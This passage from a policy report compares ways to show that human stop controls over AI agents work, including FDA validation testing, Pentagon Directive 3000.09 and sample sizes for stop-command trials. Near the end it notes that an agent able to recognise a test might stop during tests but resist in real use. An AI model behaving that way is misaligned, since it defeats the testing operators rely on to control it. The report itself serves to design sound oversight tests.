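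### Three ways to show that a control works

Regulators in other fields have used three main methods to establish that people can control a machine. The simplest is to require specific features. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over in most cases, and the American rule on flight guidance systems lists what the mode display must show. An inspector can check such requirements quickly, and every manufacturer knows what to build. But a product can have every required feature and still confuse people. The Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco confused its pilots even though it correctly displayed "HOLD".

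The second method judges how well people perform with the control. The US aviation rule 14 CFR 25.1302, adopted in 2013, requires manufacturers to show that qualified and trained crews can safely perform all the tasks the cockpit equipment is intended for. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage mistakes that can reasonably be expected. This last requirement excludes, among other things, mistakes in hand-flying and deliberate sabotage.

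The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. Its 2016 guidance on human factors describes a validation test in which:

1. the manufacturer identifies the *critical tasks*, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm;
2. it recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients;
3. they use the final design in realistic conditions, after no more training than real users would get;
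4. observers record errors, near misses and difficulties, and then ask participants what went wrong;
5. the manufacturer analyses each problem and decides whether the design needs to change.

The guidance does not set a pass rate. If one nurse in 15 gives ten times the intended dose, the manufacturer cannot simply report a 93% success rate. It has to find out why the nurse made the error and whether others would make it too.

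To apply this method to Article 14, testers would have recruiters use the ranking software, plant some bad rankings and record how many the recruiters caught. This is the most direct answer to Fink, although participants who know they are being tested may be more alert than they would be during normal work.

The third method combines realistic testing with approval by senior officials. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, it must break off or get the operator's input. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous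 weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces use them.

The directive's requirement to test against opponents who adapt is the part most worth copying for AI agents, because an attacker may try to keep an agent running after its operator has told it to stop. The directive also requires new tests after changes to a system, which matters for software that developers update every few weeks. Its weakness is that the department approves its own weapons. The directive never defines an appropriate level of judgment, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

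Some of this would be easy to apply to agents that businesses already use. In the opinion column *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for internet providers. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated jobs, including a message waiting to go to a supplier and a queued change to a customer's account. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Somebody then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, whether the agent's passwords no longer work, and whether any tasks it had passed to other agents ended too. Tsipursky reports no results from this drill.

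### How many trials are enough

Suppose a stop control works in all 15 of its trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. At a failure rate of 18%, that chance is about 5%. Fifteen clean trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 18% at the usual 95% confidence, but nothing lower. In general, for *n* trials without a failure:

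*Highest failure rate still plausible = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1% at that confidence level takes 299 trials if none fails, and 473 if one does.

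The FDA's minimum of 15 participants is reasonable for finding design problems. If half of all users could not find the stop button, the chance that all 15 participants would find it is about 1 in 33,000. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects one user in a hundred has only a 14% chance. A test this small therefore cannot show that a control is good enough for a system in which a 1% failure rate would be disastrous.

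Repeating the test with the same people does not solve this. If 15 participants each press the button 20 times, the developer has 300 trials but only 15 people. Someone who misunderstands the button may fail all 20 times, and if one person in a hundred would misunderstand it, a group of 15 may not include anyone who does. Participants also get faster with practice, as drivers did in the takeover studies.

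A developer can reduce the cost by testing the machine and the people separately. Software can send a stop command to an agent 2,995 times overnight, at random points in its work, and check each time that everything halted. This measures what happens after someone presses the button, so only the steps before that require human participants.

The automated runs count only if they resemble real use. If every run interrupts the agent while it is reading a web page, even thousands of successes are not evidence that it can be interrupted while making a payment. An agent that can recognise a test might also stop during tests but resist in real use, which is another reason to put the control where the agent cannot affect it. A major update can make earlier trials irrelevant, so a developer that ships one every month and wants to keep claiming a failure rate below 1% would need another 299 trials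 without a failure each time.
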